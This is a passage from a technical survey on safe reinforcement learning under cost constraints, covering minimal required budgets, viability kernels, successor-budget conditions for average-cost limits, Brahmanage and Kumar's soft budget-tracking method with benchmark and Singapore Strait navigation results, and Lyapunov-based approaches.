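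For example, a ship can leave harbour by a sheltered route, which costs 2 at once and nothing afterwards, or by an open route, which costs nothing at once. The open route leads to clear water 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise to a congested lane, where the ship incurs a cost of 10 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the sheltered route requires a budget of 2 and the open route a budget of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A ship with a budget of 5 must take the sheltered route, even though the open route costs only 0.009 on average.

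The calculation depends on whether the congested lane is possible, not on how likely it is. The requirement would still be 9 if the lane were a thousand times rarer, and would drop to zero only if the lane were impossible.

The required budget is a reserve for the worst case, and the agent can use it later if the worst does not happen. A ship that starts with 9, takes the open route and finds clear water has 10 left, measured in the next step's units, and may use all of it.

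### Castellano and colleagues: counting damage

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) introduced the minimal required budget in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. They study a simpler kind of cost, in which each step does either one unit of damage or none, and later damage counts as much as early damage. A run ends when the system reaches a terminal state. The agent must maximise its expected reward while keeping total damage in every run to at most Δ units.

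They first show that the agent needs some memory. Their example has one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward of 1, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state, while going right ends the run. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right, for a reward of Δ. A policy that ignores past damage has to use the same probability of going left every time. If that probability is positive, however small, the agent may go left more than Δ times in a row, so the only such policy that respects the limit always goes right and earns nothing.

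Under an average limit, policies based only on the current state can match the expected reward of any policy that uses the whole history. Under an every-run limit, a policy also needs one number from the history, the damage still allowed. Castellano and colleagues add this remaining budget to the state, which replaces each original state with Δ + 1 copies. The sequence of budgets can be worked out from the times at which damage occurred, and vice versa, so every policy for the original system corresponds to one for the enlarged system with the same reward and damage. In the enlarged system, the limit becomes a ban on overspending, which is equivalent to limiting average overspending to zero. By known results for average limits, policies based on the current state and remaining budget are therefore enough.

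Their recursion for the minimal required budget is

k(s, a) = max { d(s, a, s′) + minₐ′ k(s′, a′) }, over every possible s′,

where d is 1 if the move to s′ can do damage and 0 if it cannot. A policy that looks only at the current state and remaining budget respects the limit exactly when it gives zero probability to every action whose k exceeds that budget. In the example, going left requires a budget of 1 and going right requires 0, so the agent may go left as long as it has any budget and must then go right.

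#### Why the least solution is the right one

With discounting and bounded costs, the recursion for m has only one bounded solution. Without discounting, the recursion for k has many, because adding the same number to every value gives another solution. In the example, 4 for going left, 3 for going right and 3 for the terminal state also satisfy it. An agent using these values would require a budget of 3 in the terminal state, where it needs none.

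Castellano and colleagues set k to zero everywhere and apply the recursion repeatedly. After n rounds, k is the damage the agent must allow for in the next n steps if it acts as well as possible and has the worst luck. k never falls from one round to the next, and it never exceeds the true requirement, because the damage in n steps cannot be greater than the damage in a whole run.

The values also cannot settle below the true requirement. Suppose they have settled and the agent always takes the action with the smallest k. By the recursion, k falls by at least 1 each time a move does damage. Since k is never negative, the total damage is at most its starting value. That starting value is therefore a sufficient budget, so it is at least the true requirement. Since the values cannot settle above the requirement either, the two are equal. Every other non-negative solution of the recursion lies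 above the values of every round, so the true requirement is the smallest such solution. For some actions the values rise forever, so no finite budget is enough.

#### How much data the recursion needs

Since k depends only on which moves are possible, an agent that does not know the probabilities only has to find out which of them are positive. Castellano and colleagues assume access to a simulator that can start from any state with any action. If every possible outcome has probability at least μ, then

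N ≥ (1/μ) log( 2|S|²|A| / δ )

samples of each state-action pair are enough to observe every possible outcome at least once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The reason is that N samples miss a particular outcome with probability at most (1 − μ)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−μN), and there are at most 2|S|²|A| outcomes to miss.

For 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,590 samples for each state-action pair, or 636,000 in all. Learning a policy whose reward is within ε of the best takes a number of samples proportional to 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million per pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. Castellano and colleagues conclude that the minimal budget can be learned from very few samples.

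The number of samples per pair depends heavily on μ, which the agent usually doesn't know. It rises to about 16 million if the rarest damaging outcome has a probability of one in a million. Missing such an outcome is also worse than misjudging its probability, because missing it makes the calculated requirement too low, and the agent accepts an action it should reject.

#### The experiment with a limit of 5

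Castellano and colleagues compare the every-run limit with an average limit in their one-state example. Under an every-run limit of Δ = 5, the agent that tracks its budget goes left five times and then right, so it incurs exactly 5 units of damage in every run. Under an average limit of c, their policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. Its expected damage is exactly c, but the damage varies widely between runs. For c = 5, the probability of going left is 5/6, so one run in six ends with no damage and about one in three exceeds 5 units.

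In a second version, going left always earns 1 but does damage only 60% of the time. The agent with the every-run limit can now go left until it has taken damage five times, so it earns at least 5 in every run and about 8.3 on average.

The damage varies so widely because the policy chosen, among several optimal ones, has no memory. The average limit does not force this variation, since going left exactly five times has the same expected damage of 5 and earns the same expected reward. In this example, tracking the budget makes every run safe without reducing the expected reward, because the agent can use the budget one unit at a time. The ship had to choose between a cost of 10 and a cost of 0, so the every-run limit of 5 took away all its reward.

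### When the damage has to stop

Without discounting, a unit of damage counts in full however late it occurs, so a run that lasts for ever can stay within a finite budget only if the damage eventually stops. In a system with finitely many states, the agent must therefore be able to reach a region where it can avoid all further damage for ever, even if it is unlucky on the way. This region is the kernel for a budget of zero.

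If there is no such region, no budget is large enough and the kernel is empty. For example, a machine that wears a little every hour it runs cannot run forever on a fixed allowance of wear. Castellano and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that every policy eventually reaches the terminal state. Their example does not quite satisfy this assumption, because an agent that always goes left never reaches the terminal state, but the recursion still gives the right answer.

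With discounting, the requirement is finite for every system, at most c_max/(1 − γ), but the limit allows damage to continue for ever. With γ = 1/2, an agent with a budget of 2 can incur a cost of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 1,000 takes only about 0.00004 from the initial budget. A discounted limit suits costs that matter less when they come later, such as interest-bearing expenses. For injuries or collisions, the undiscounted count is closer to what a designer usually wants to limit.

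### Outside the kernel, failure may be unlikely

In a deterministic system, an agent that leaves the kernel is certain to violate the constraint. When transitions are random, leaving the kernel means that no policy can rule out a violation, though a violation may be very unlikely.

The check does not help an agent in this position choose an action. Suppose the ship at the harbour has a budget of 1. The sheltered route requires 2 and the open route 9, so neither passes. If the ship then took the route with the smaller requirement, the sheltered one, it would be certain to overspend, whereas on the open route it would overspend once in 1,000 voyages.

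An agent outside the kernel therefore needs a different quantity, the probability of staying safe. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, calculate it for a robot on a grid of 16 cells, some of which hold obstacles. The robot can face in four directions. When it drives forward, it reaches the intended cell 80% of the time and drifts left or right 10% of the time each. Once it reaches one particular cell, it stays there for ever. Gao and colleagues compute the set of positions from which the robot can avoid all obstacles for ever with a probability of at least 90%. Requiring certainty would exclude any position from which drift might cause a collision before the robot reached permanent safety.

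They also prove that an agent can have a guaranteed positive chance of staying in a set forever only if the set contains a smaller set in which the agent can remain with certainty.

### Unbounded noise

Many models of physical systems add a normally distributed disturbance to every step. A normal distribution has no largest value, so every next state is possible, including the forbidden ones. No action is therefore viable, and the every-run kernel is empty, no matter how good the controller is or how small the disturbance usually is.

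Lowering the required probability does not help if the agent must stay safe for ever. If each step carries at least a fixed chance p of leaving the safe set, the probability of surviving n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, a 2021 survey, gives the general result for systems with continuous states and a closed, bounded safe set. The probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every state exactly when the safe set contains no absorbing set, meaning a set that the system never leaves once it is inside.

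One solution is to assume that the noise is bounded. Gao and colleagues do this for a two-dimensional linear system by cutting off a normally distributed disturbance at 0.05 in each direction. They obtain a set in which the system can stay forever with a probability of at least 80%. But 0.05 is only 1.5 standard deviations, and without the cutoff the disturbance would exceed it in each coordinate about 13% of the time. The guarantee holds forever only because the model excludes these larger disturbances.

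The other option is to require safety only for a limited time. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) do this in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* because the noise in their system is unbounded. Their kernel contains the states from which some policy keeps the system safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Finite-horizon and probabilistic kernels

The limited horizon and the limited probability are separate changes to the definition. Limiting only the horizon gives the set Kₙ of states from which the agent can guarantee safety for n steps. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) uses these sets for deterministic systems. Each set contains the next, since a state that is safe for ten steps is also safe for nine. All of them contain the kernel, so every Kₙ is an outer approximation of it and may include doomed states. For example, the braking car's state with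 5 free cells and a speed of 4 is in K₂ but not in K₃.

Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, change the probability as well. Let Wₙ(s) be the highest probability with which any policy can keep the system safe from s for n steps. It is zero in a forbidden state. In a safe state W₀(s) = 1, and

Wₙ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Wₙ₋₁(s′).

The stochastic viability kernel at confidence level β is the set of states with Wₙ(s) ≥ β. In a system with finitely many states, the kernel at β = 1 is the every-run kernel for n steps. If the system is also deterministic, this kernel is the ordinary finite-horizon kernel.

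Doyen and De Lara illustrate how small risks build up. In their example, a point must stay within the positions −1, 0 and 1. At each step the controller moves it by 1 in either direction, and a disturbance has a 1% chance of moving it another 1 to the left and a 1% chance of moving it another 1 to the right. From −1 or 1, the controller can move the point back to 0, where a single disturbance cannot push it out. Whenever the point is at 0, the controller has to move it to an edge, and there is a 1% chance that the disturbance pushes it out.

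They report a probability of about 67% of surviving 40 steps from 0, but their calculation contains an error. It assumes the point at 0 usually stays there and faces the 1% risk at nearly every step. Under the rules they state, the point moves to an edge and faces the risk at about every second step. With the correct moves, their recursion gives about 82%. Their conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because a risk of 1% at a time adds up to nearly one in five over 40 steps.

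The room heating example in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* shows the same effect over a longer period. The controller has to keep a room between 23 and 28 °C despite a normally distributed disturbance every minute. Gao and colleagues find that, from any temperature in this range, it can do so for 50 minutes with a probability of at least 98%. The room is still in the range at the end of a successful period, so the same guarantee applies to the next one. Covering 24 hours takes 29 periods, which lowers the guaranteed probability to 0.98²⁹, about 56%.

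The probability of staying safe for ever is the largest solution, not exceeding 1, of the equation for W without the index n. Solving the equation is not enough to find this probability, because W = 0 everywhere is always a solution too. To reach the largest solution, the calculation starts with 1 in every safe state and works downwards, whereas the calculation for the minimal budget started from zero and worked up to the smallest solution. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, study systems without a choice of actions and trace the extra solutions to absorbing sets. They also point out that the error bounds for standard approximations of continuous systems grow in proportion to the number of steps, so a calculation that is accurate for 50 steps may give no useful estimate for an unlimited future.

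### Dividing a failure probability among successors

A kernel defined by a limit on the probability of failure does not give a one-step check in the same way as the every-run kernel. Suppose an agent may fail with probability at most 10%, and the kernel is the set of states from which it can stay within that limit. The obvious check is that the next state must also be in the kernel.

This check can reject good actions. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with no risk or to a state where even the best policy fails 20% of the time. The overall risk is 10%, which is acceptable, but the check rejects the action because the second state is outside the kernel.

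Allowing the next state to be outside the kernel 10% of the time is worse, because the check can then accept disastrous behaviour. Suppose an agent in a dangerous area can either leave at once, with a 10% risk of failure and complete safety afterwards, or stay for another step, also with a 10% risk, and then face the same choice. The area is in the kernel because leaving at once keeps the risk at 10%. Staying also passes the check, because the agent is still in the kernel at the next step 90% of the time. An agent that always stays therefore passes the check at every step but is certain to fail eventually, because the check allows a new 10% risk each time, regardless of the risks already taken.

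The allowance has to become part of the state, as the budget did. Let δ be the failure probability that the agent is still allowed, and let h(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s, with h = 1 for a forbidden state. After an action, the agent assigns an allowance δ(s′) to each possible successor, subject to two conditions:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) δ(s′) ≤ δ, and δ(s′) ≥ h(s′) for every possible s′.

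Such a division exists if and only if Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ≤ δ, so this inequality is the correct one-step check. The action with risks of zero and 20% passes, because the agent can give the two successors exactly those allowances. Staying in the dangerous area fails, because the total would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

Gao and colleagues obtain a simpler test by fixing the division in advance. Inside a set Q, let R be a smaller set in which the agent can stay with certainty, and let β be the required probability of staying in Q for ever. In R the agent only takes actions that keep it there. Elsewhere in Q, an action passes if

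P(next state in R) + β P(next state in Q but outside R) ≥ β.

The test assigns a success probability of 1 once the agent reaches R and β anywhere else in Q. An agent that always chooses passing actions stays in Q forever with probability at least β. When β = 0.9, staying in the dangerous area scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and fails.

The every-run check needed only a list of possible successors, because the remaining budget had to be enough for each one. These tests also need the probabilities, because an agent can accept a high risk in one successor if the risk in the others is low enough.

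## Limits on average cost when outcomes are random

Under a limit on average cost, an agent may exceed the limit on some runs if it stays far enough below it on others. This kind of limit also has a one-step condition, but subtracting the cost incurred so far no longer gives the agent's remaining budget. The agent has to choose how much budget to carry into each possible next state.

### Why subtracting costs no longer works

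Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 and there is no discounting. An action has no immediate cost and leads with equal probability to state A, where the least future cost is 0, or to state B, where it is 2. The least expected cost after this action is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the action meets the average limit. It does not meet the every-run limit, under which the action's minimal required budget is 2 because the agent may reach B.

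If the agent takes the action and tracks its budget exactly, it arrives in either state with a budget of 1 left. It needs 2 in B, so every action there fails the test Q* ≤ b.

Following the lowest-cost policy whenever this happens does not guarantee the average limit, as Brahmanage and Kumar point out. In the example, the agent has 1 left in its budget in A and may use it, while the lowest cost it can incur in B is 2. The average is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, which exceeds the budget. To meet the limit, the agent must incur no cost in A, even though it has incurred none so far, because this offsets the excess in B.

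In a deterministic system, an action that passes this test leaves enough budget for the one state that follows. With random outcomes, Q* contains an average over the possible next states,

Q*(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′),

and an action can pass because V* is low on average, although it is high in some of the possible next states.

### A budget for each possible next state

The kernel is still the set of pairs (s, b) with b ≥ V*(s), where V* is now the smallest expected cost. In such a pair, the agent picks an action a and assigns a budget b′(s′) to each state that might follow. The choice is acceptable if

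b′(s′) ≥ V*(s′) for every possible s′, and c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) b′(s′) ≤ b.

The inequality for each s′ keeps the agent in the kernel whichever next state occurs, and the inequality for the average keeps the average cost within the limit. In the example, the only choice that satisfies both is to assign 0 to A and 2 to B.

Acceptable budgets exist if and only if Q*(s, a) ≤ b. This is because the smallest budget that can be assigned to each next state s′ is b′(s′) = V*(s′), and these budgets make the left side of the average inequality equal to Q*(s, a). The test for an action is therefore the same as in a deterministic system, and only the budget update changes.

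To prove that the condition is sufficient, suppose the agent makes an acceptable choice at every step. The cost of step t is then at most bₜ minus γ times the expected value of bₜ₊₁. Averaged over all runs, the telescoping sum used for exact tracking now gives

E[c₀ + γc₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹cₙ₋₁] ≤ b − γⁿE[bₙ].

The budgets never fall below V*, which is nonnegative, so the right side is at most b. Since this holds for every n, the expected cost of the whole run is at most b.

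The condition is also necessary. Suppose a policy picks a definite action at each step, perhaps using the whole history, and its expected cost from s is at most b. If its first action is a, we can set each budget b′(s′) to the policy's expected cost from s′ onward. No policy can achieve less than V*(s′), so each budget is large enough. The policy's expected cost from s is c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) b′(s′), which is at most b, so the average inequality also holds. The same argument applies from each s′ with budget b′(s′) and at every later step, so the policy passes the condition throughout with these budgets.

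In Haviv's example, the 5% limit that Chong and colleagues obtained at y is a successor budget of this kind. Once the agent at y has this number, it can ignore the unlucky branch.

A successor budget can exceed the current budget even when no cost is negative. When an agent lands in B, its budget rises from 1 to 2, and its run costs twice the original limit. The limit on average cost allows this as long as the runs through A cost nothing.

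### Policies that choose at random

If a fair coin decides whether the ship takes a route with cost 10 or one with cost 0, its expected cost is 5, which meets an average limit of 5. But the first route has Q* = 10, so it fails the test Q* ≤ 5. Testing each action separately therefore rules out some randomized policies that meet the limit.

The solution is to treat the coin as one more random outcome. The agent assigns a budget bₐ ≥ Q*(s, a) to each action it might draw, such that

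Σ π(a | s) bₐ ≤ b,

and then divides bₐ among the states that might follow a. The ship assigns 10 to the short route and 0 to the long one, which average 5. Both proofs carry over, with the draw as an extra step.

Randomising can also make the computation easier. Chang cites a proof by Eugene Feinberg that finding the best policy with one fixed action per state is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP. When the policy may randomise, the problem is a linear program.

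### Optimising over the successor budgets

Once the budget is part of the state, the best reward satisfies a Bellman equation in which the agent chooses the budgets along with the action:

U*(s, b) = max { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U*(s′, b′(s′)) }, over all acceptable a and b′.

Chang credits Richard Chen and Gilmer Blankenship with equations of this type for policies that may use the history but not randomise. They published the equations in 2004 without an algorithm. Chen and Feinberg later added an algorithm that solves problems with longer and longer horizons. Chang considers it hard to use because each step involves maximising over functions that assign a budget to every state.

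Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, develop the theory for a finite number of steps. For each state and step, they define a set of feasible thresholds that runs from the smallest achievable future cost to an upper bound on any policy's future cost. The agent may choose any action and any feasible thresholds for the possible next states, provided that together they meet its current threshold. They prove that the optimal values satisfy the recursion and that the choices that solve it form an optimal policy, which depends on the history only through the current threshold.

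They also replace the average over next states with a more general one-step risk measure ρ, so the condition becomes c(s, a) + ρ(b′) ≤ b. Among other requirements, higher costs must never lower the risk, and adding a fixed cost must raise it by the same amount. The average meets these requirements, and so does the maximum, which turns the condition into the every-run check. A measure between the two is the average plus λ times the average amount by which the cost exceeds its mean.

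Chow and Pavone illustrate the effect with a machine that needs maintenance. Suppose a working machine fails in the next period with probability 10% after maintenance and 40% without it, and a failure costs 0.5. If only the average cost is limited, no policy can meet a limit below 0.05, maintenance is necessary for limits from 0.05 up to 0.2, and at 0.2 or above the operator can skip maintenance. With the extra term and λ = 1, these boundaries rise to 0.095 and 0.32, so limits from 0.2 up to 0.32 now require maintenance too.

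Other natural limits do not break down into single steps. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015), Chow and Pavone give an example with a limit on the variance of the total cost. An agent incurs a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability at the first step. If it then incurs a cost of 10 in either case, its total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. Under a stricter limit on variance, the agent has to choose a cost of 20 instead of 10 after a first cost of 0, so that its total is 20 in both cases.

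Solving the recursion takes a lot of computation because a budget can be any number in a range and the agent needs one for each possible next state. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm for Stochastic Control with Risk Constraints*, restrict the budgets to a grid. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the error in the optimal value is at most proportional to the grid spacing. The grid contains only acceptable choices, so the resulting policy still satisfies the limit. However, with 100 budget levels and five possible next states, each action has 10 billion budget combinations, and the program has to rule out most of them without examining each one.

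In 2016 Craig Boutilier and Tyler Lu used the idea to divide a shared budget among many separate decision processes, calculating the best reward as a function of the budget. In 2019 Nicolas Carrara and colleagues made the next budget part of the agent's action and trained neural networks to choose it.

### Giving every next state the same surplus

Brahmanage and Kumar avoid the search by fixing the division in advance. Their rule, which they call soft budget-tracking, is

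b′(s′) = V*(s′) + (b − Q*(s, a)) / γ.

The surplus b − Q*(s, a) is the part of the budget that the agent would not need if it took action a and then kept its costs as low as possible. The soft rule divides this surplus by γ, as in exact tracking, and adds it to each next state's least future cost to get that state's budget. Every next state therefore has the same surplus, whereas exact tracking makes the whole budget the same.

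The budgets it produces are always acceptable. If the action passes the test Q*(s, a) ≤ b, the surplus is not negative, so b′(s′) ≥ V*(s′) in every next state. The average inequality holds exactly:

c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) b′(s′) = c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) + b − Q*(s, a) = b.

The sufficiency proof shows that any policy that takes only actions with Q* ≤ b and updates its budget in this way has an expected cost of at most b. Brahmanage and Kumar prove the same result by induction on the number of steps. When the outcome is certain, V*(s′) cancels with part of Q*(s, a), and the rule reduces to exact tracking.

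If the starting state is random, the initial budget B is divided in the same way: each starting state s₀ receives V*(s₀) plus the surplus, which is B minus the average of V* over all starting states. For example, suppose a run is equally likely to start in a state with a least future cost of 0 or one with a least future cost of 2. The average is 1, so B = 1.5 leaves a surplus of 0.5, and the two states receive 0.5 and 2.5. The only requirement is that B is at least the average of V*, since no policy could meet the limit with a smaller budget.

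### What the fixed division gives up

Suppose the agent's budget in the example with A and B rises to 2. The surplus is now 1, so the soft rule assigns 1 to A and 3 to B. Suppose also that A offers an action that costs 2 and earns a reward of 10, while no action in B earns a reward. The agent has only 1 in A and may not take the action, while the extra 1 in B goes unused. Assigning 2 to each state keeps the same average, allows the action and earns an average reward of 5.

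The soft rule cannot find this division because it uses only costs, and the best division depends on where the budget would yield the most reward. Brahmanage and Kumar's test also applies to each action separately, so it rules out the ship's coin toss. They acknowledge that their condition may exclude policies that respect the limit.

The loss also appears in an example that Chow and Pavone adapt from Haviv. A person has a 10% chance of winning a lottery and then either squanders or saves money. The average chance of bankruptcy must not exceed 30%.

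| Lottery | Choice | Satisfaction | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win | Save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose | Squander | 20 | 40% |
| Lose | Save | 10 | 20% |

A person who always saves has an average risk of 18.5%, which leaves a surplus of 11.5 percentage points. The soft rule therefore allows a risk of 16.5% after a win and 31.5% after a loss. Neither is high enough to permit squandering, so the person always saves and has an average satisfaction of 12.

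Chow and Pavone obtain the same two limits but wrongly give 12 as the optimum. Limits of 100% after a win and 20% after a loss average 28% and allow the person to squander a win, which raises the average satisfaction to 14. Their formula for updating the limit, which adds the change in the optimal policy's future risk, is sound. With the correct optimal policy, it gives limits of 102% and 22%, which permit that policy. However, using the formula requires knowing the optimal policy. A person who may choose at random can do better by saving every win and squandering after about 64% of losses, which gives an average satisfaction of 17.75 at an average risk of exactly 30%.

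### Learning a policy from recorded data

The soft rule's advantage is that an agent can learn it without knowing the reward or the probabilities. Brahmanage and Kumar train a policy in three stages from a fixed set of recorded transitions.

1. They estimate V* and Q* from the recorded costs, ignoring the rewards. They use implicit Q-learning, a method that never needs to guess the cost of an action missing from the data. It fits V to the recorded actions' Q-values with a lopsided squared error. For instance, it may give a weight of 0.8 to errors where Q is below V and 0.2 to errors where Q is above it, which pulls V towards the cheapest recorded actions.
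2. They attach a budget to each recorded transition. The program draws b at random between Q*(s, a) and the largest possible discounted cost, c_max/(1 − γ), and calculates b′ with the soft rule. Since b is never below Q*(s, a), the recorded action always passes the test. Costly actions stay in the data and appear only with large budgets.
3. They apply implicit Q-learning again, this time to maximise reward in the enlarged system. The policy imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that lead to higher rewards than usual.

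The finished policy does not explicitly check that Q* ≤ b. Brahmanage and Kumar rely on the policy's similarity to the training data, in which every action passes this check, and report that they needed no extra penalty. Their theorem assumes that the policy never takes an action that fails the check, so it does not strictly cover the learned policy, even if the learned cost estimates are exact.

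The benchmark tests depart from the theory in another way. Each run has a maximum length of H steps, and the program recalculates the budget at every step from the cost C that the agent has actually paid:

b = (B − C) / (H − t) × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴴ⁻ᵗ⁻¹).

This spreads the remaining allowance evenly over the remaining steps and converts it to a discounted total. With an allowance of 20, 100 steps left and γ = 0.99, the budget is 0.2 × 63.4 = 12.7. The benchmarks therefore test policies trained with the soft rule, but the budget at run time depends on the cost incurred so far.

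### Results on a grid, in simulators and at sea

Brahmanage and Kumar compare the soft rule with the true optimum in a small grid world. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise in one of the other three directions. They vary p between 0.6 and 1 and use cost budgets of 0.1 and 1. Because they know the model, they apply the soft rule directly and solve the enlarged problem by linear programming. The policy stays within the budget wherever any policy can. Its reward is slightly below the optimum when p is less than 1 and matches it when p is 1.

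The larger comparison covers 38 simulated robot and driving tasks from three suites. In the table, BCRL is Brahmanage and Kumar's method, and the other four are earlier methods that also work with any budget. Each cell gives the normalised reward, then the cost as a multiple of the limit, each with its spread. The results combine three training runs, three cost limits and 20 test episodes for each.

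| Method | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 0.38 ± 0.17; 0.57 ± 0.68 | 0.58 ± 0.09; 0.67 ± 0.46 | 0.69 ± 0.16; 0.81 ± 0.27 |
| CAPS | 0.36 ± 0.34; 0.76 ± 1.43 | 0.57 ± 0.25; 0.86 ± 1.82 | 0.38 ± 0.34; 0.54 ± 0.69 |
| CDT | 0.54 ± 0.21; 1.06 ± 0.59 | 0.68 ± 0.19; 1.04 ± 1.65 | 0.42 ± 0.31; 0.80 ± 0.61 |
| LSPC | 0.34 ± 0.19; 1.10 ± 1.75 | 0.60 ± 0.10; 1.01 ± 1.35 | 0.74 ± 0.13; 1.24 ± 0.89 |
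| CCAC | 0.41 ± 0.46; 3.18 ± 5.24 | 0.54 ± 0.30; 1.07 ± 2.04 | −0.06 ± 0.02; 0.07 ± 0.06 |

BCRL's average cost was below the limit on all 38 tasks, and it earned the highest reward of any method within the limit on 16 of them. CAPS, which trains several policies and switches between them as the budget runs down, stayed below the limit on 34. The difference in reward between the two is negligible in SafetyGym and BulletGym but large in MetaDrive. Training took BCRL between 7 and 18 minutes per task on average, while some other methods needed two or three hours.

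An average cost below the limit does not guarantee that most runs stay below it. BCRL's average cost met the limit on both the PointButton1 and CarRun tasks, at 0.79 ± 2.10 and 0.98 ± 0.72 times the limit. The spread on PointButton1 is so large that some runs must have had costs several times the limit.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether the soft rule is necessary. Brahmanage and Kumar trained a second version with exact tracking, and like the soft version, it kept average cost below the limit on all 38 tasks. They use this version for the MetaDrive results because it earned a reward of 0.69 there, compared with 0.48 for the soft version. The MetaDrive simulator is deterministic, so the two rules would be identical if the learned values were exact. The gap in reward probably comes from errors in those values.

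Some of the results are sensitive to the settings, especially the weight in the lopsided error, and the best weight differs between tasks. On BallRun, the cost was 0.07 times the limit with a weight of 0.2 but 3.09 times the limit with a weight of 0.3. On HopperVelocity, the smaller weight was unsafe, with a cost of 1.19 times the limit, compared with 0.80 times for the larger weight. Brahmanage and Kumar chose the weight separately for each suite.

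The comparison with LSPC also depends on how the final policy is chosen. LSPC's inventors evaluated the policy throughout training and reported the best version, which requires a simulator. When Brahmanage and Kumar allowed this for both methods, LSPC stayed within the limit on 37 of the 38 tasks. On the MetaDrive tasks, it earned slightly more reward than BCRL at about half the cost.

#### The Singapore Strait

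For the ship-navigation test, Brahmanage and Kumar used two years of vessel-tracking data from the Singapore Strait, with about 125,000 voyages and 14 million transitions. A ship receives a reward of 100 for coming within 200 metres of its destination and incurs a cost of 1 at every ten-second step that ends within 555 metres of another vessel, which experts regard as a close-quarters situation. They tested the policies in the most congested fifth of the scenarios, with three training runs and 100 voyages for each.

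| Navigator | Share of time at close quarters | Voyages that reached the goal | Average distance from the captain's course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captain | 0.30 | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 88% ± 3% | 52 ± 11 m |
| CAPS | 0.23 ± 0.05 | 73% ± 16% | 87 ± 20 m |
| LSPC | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 23% ± 10% | 252 ± 23 m |
| CCAC | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0% | 371 ± 27 m |

BCRL reached the goal most often among the learned policies. It also spent slightly less time at close quarters than the captains, although the difference is only a little larger than the spread. The methods with the lowest close-quarters rates mostly failed to complete the voyage. CCAC's ships averaged 21 metres per second, almost five times the captains' speed.

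The test is a weak check on safety because the other vessels replay their recorded courses and cannot give way, and because a close-quarters situation is not necessarily a near-collision. The results also compare rates between methods and do not show whether the policy kept its average cost within a set budget, as the theory guarantees.

### Lyapunov functions

Another approach ties the budget to the state, so that the agent does not have to carry it along. In 2018 Yinlam Chow, Ofir Nachum and colleagues proposed this in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases as a system runs, which engineers use to prove that the system is stable. Here it is a function L(s) ≥ 0 with L(s₀) ≤ B at the starting state s₀, and the policy must satisfy

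Σ π(a | s) { c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) L(s′) } ≤ L(s) in every state s.

This is the condition on successor budgets with b′(s′) = L(s′). By the same cancelling sum, the expected cost is at most L(s₀), and therefore at most B.

To find a suitable L, the method starts from a baseline policy that already respects the limit. Let J(s) be the baseline's expected future cost. With discounting, one can spread its unused budget evenly by allowing an extra cost of ε = (1 − γ)(B − J(s₀)) at every step, which gives L(s) = J(s) + ε/(1 − γ). The condition then becomes

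Σ π(a | s) { c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) } ≤ J(s) + ε.

The algorithm finds the highest-reward policy that satisfies this condition in every state, makes it the new baseline and repeats. The old baseline always satisfies its own condition, so the reward never falls between rounds. Every policy the algorithm finds also stays within the limit.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy can fail the test for one L and still meet the limit. In the example with A and B and a budget of 2, suppose the baseline always takes the lowest-cost action, for an average cost of 1. Without discounting, spreading the unused 1 over two steps allows an extra 0.5 at each, so L is 0.5 in A and 2.5 in B. With this L, the agent may take the action costing 2 in A only a quarter of the time. But L = 2 in both states is also a valid Lyapunov function, and it allows that action every time.

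Repeating the procedure with each new policy as the baseline reduces the loss. The agent may take the action 44% of the time, then 58%, and the share approaches 100% over further rounds. The soft rule stays at its division of 1 and 3 because it always measures the surplus against the lowest-cost policy.

In principle, a budget that depends only on the state is enough for an average limit with a fixed starting point. This is because some optimal policy chooses actions from the current state alone, and its future cost J is a Lyapunov function that permits that policy. Finding J directly would require solving the original problem, so the method approaches it in rounds.

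In 2019 Chow and colleagues extended the method to continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, and tested it on simulated robots and on a real robot navigating indoors. Chang applies the same kind of local test to policies with one fixed action per state. In this test, the limit in each state is the future cost of a reference policy. Chang's algorithm also improves the policy in rounds, but it may stop at a local optimum.

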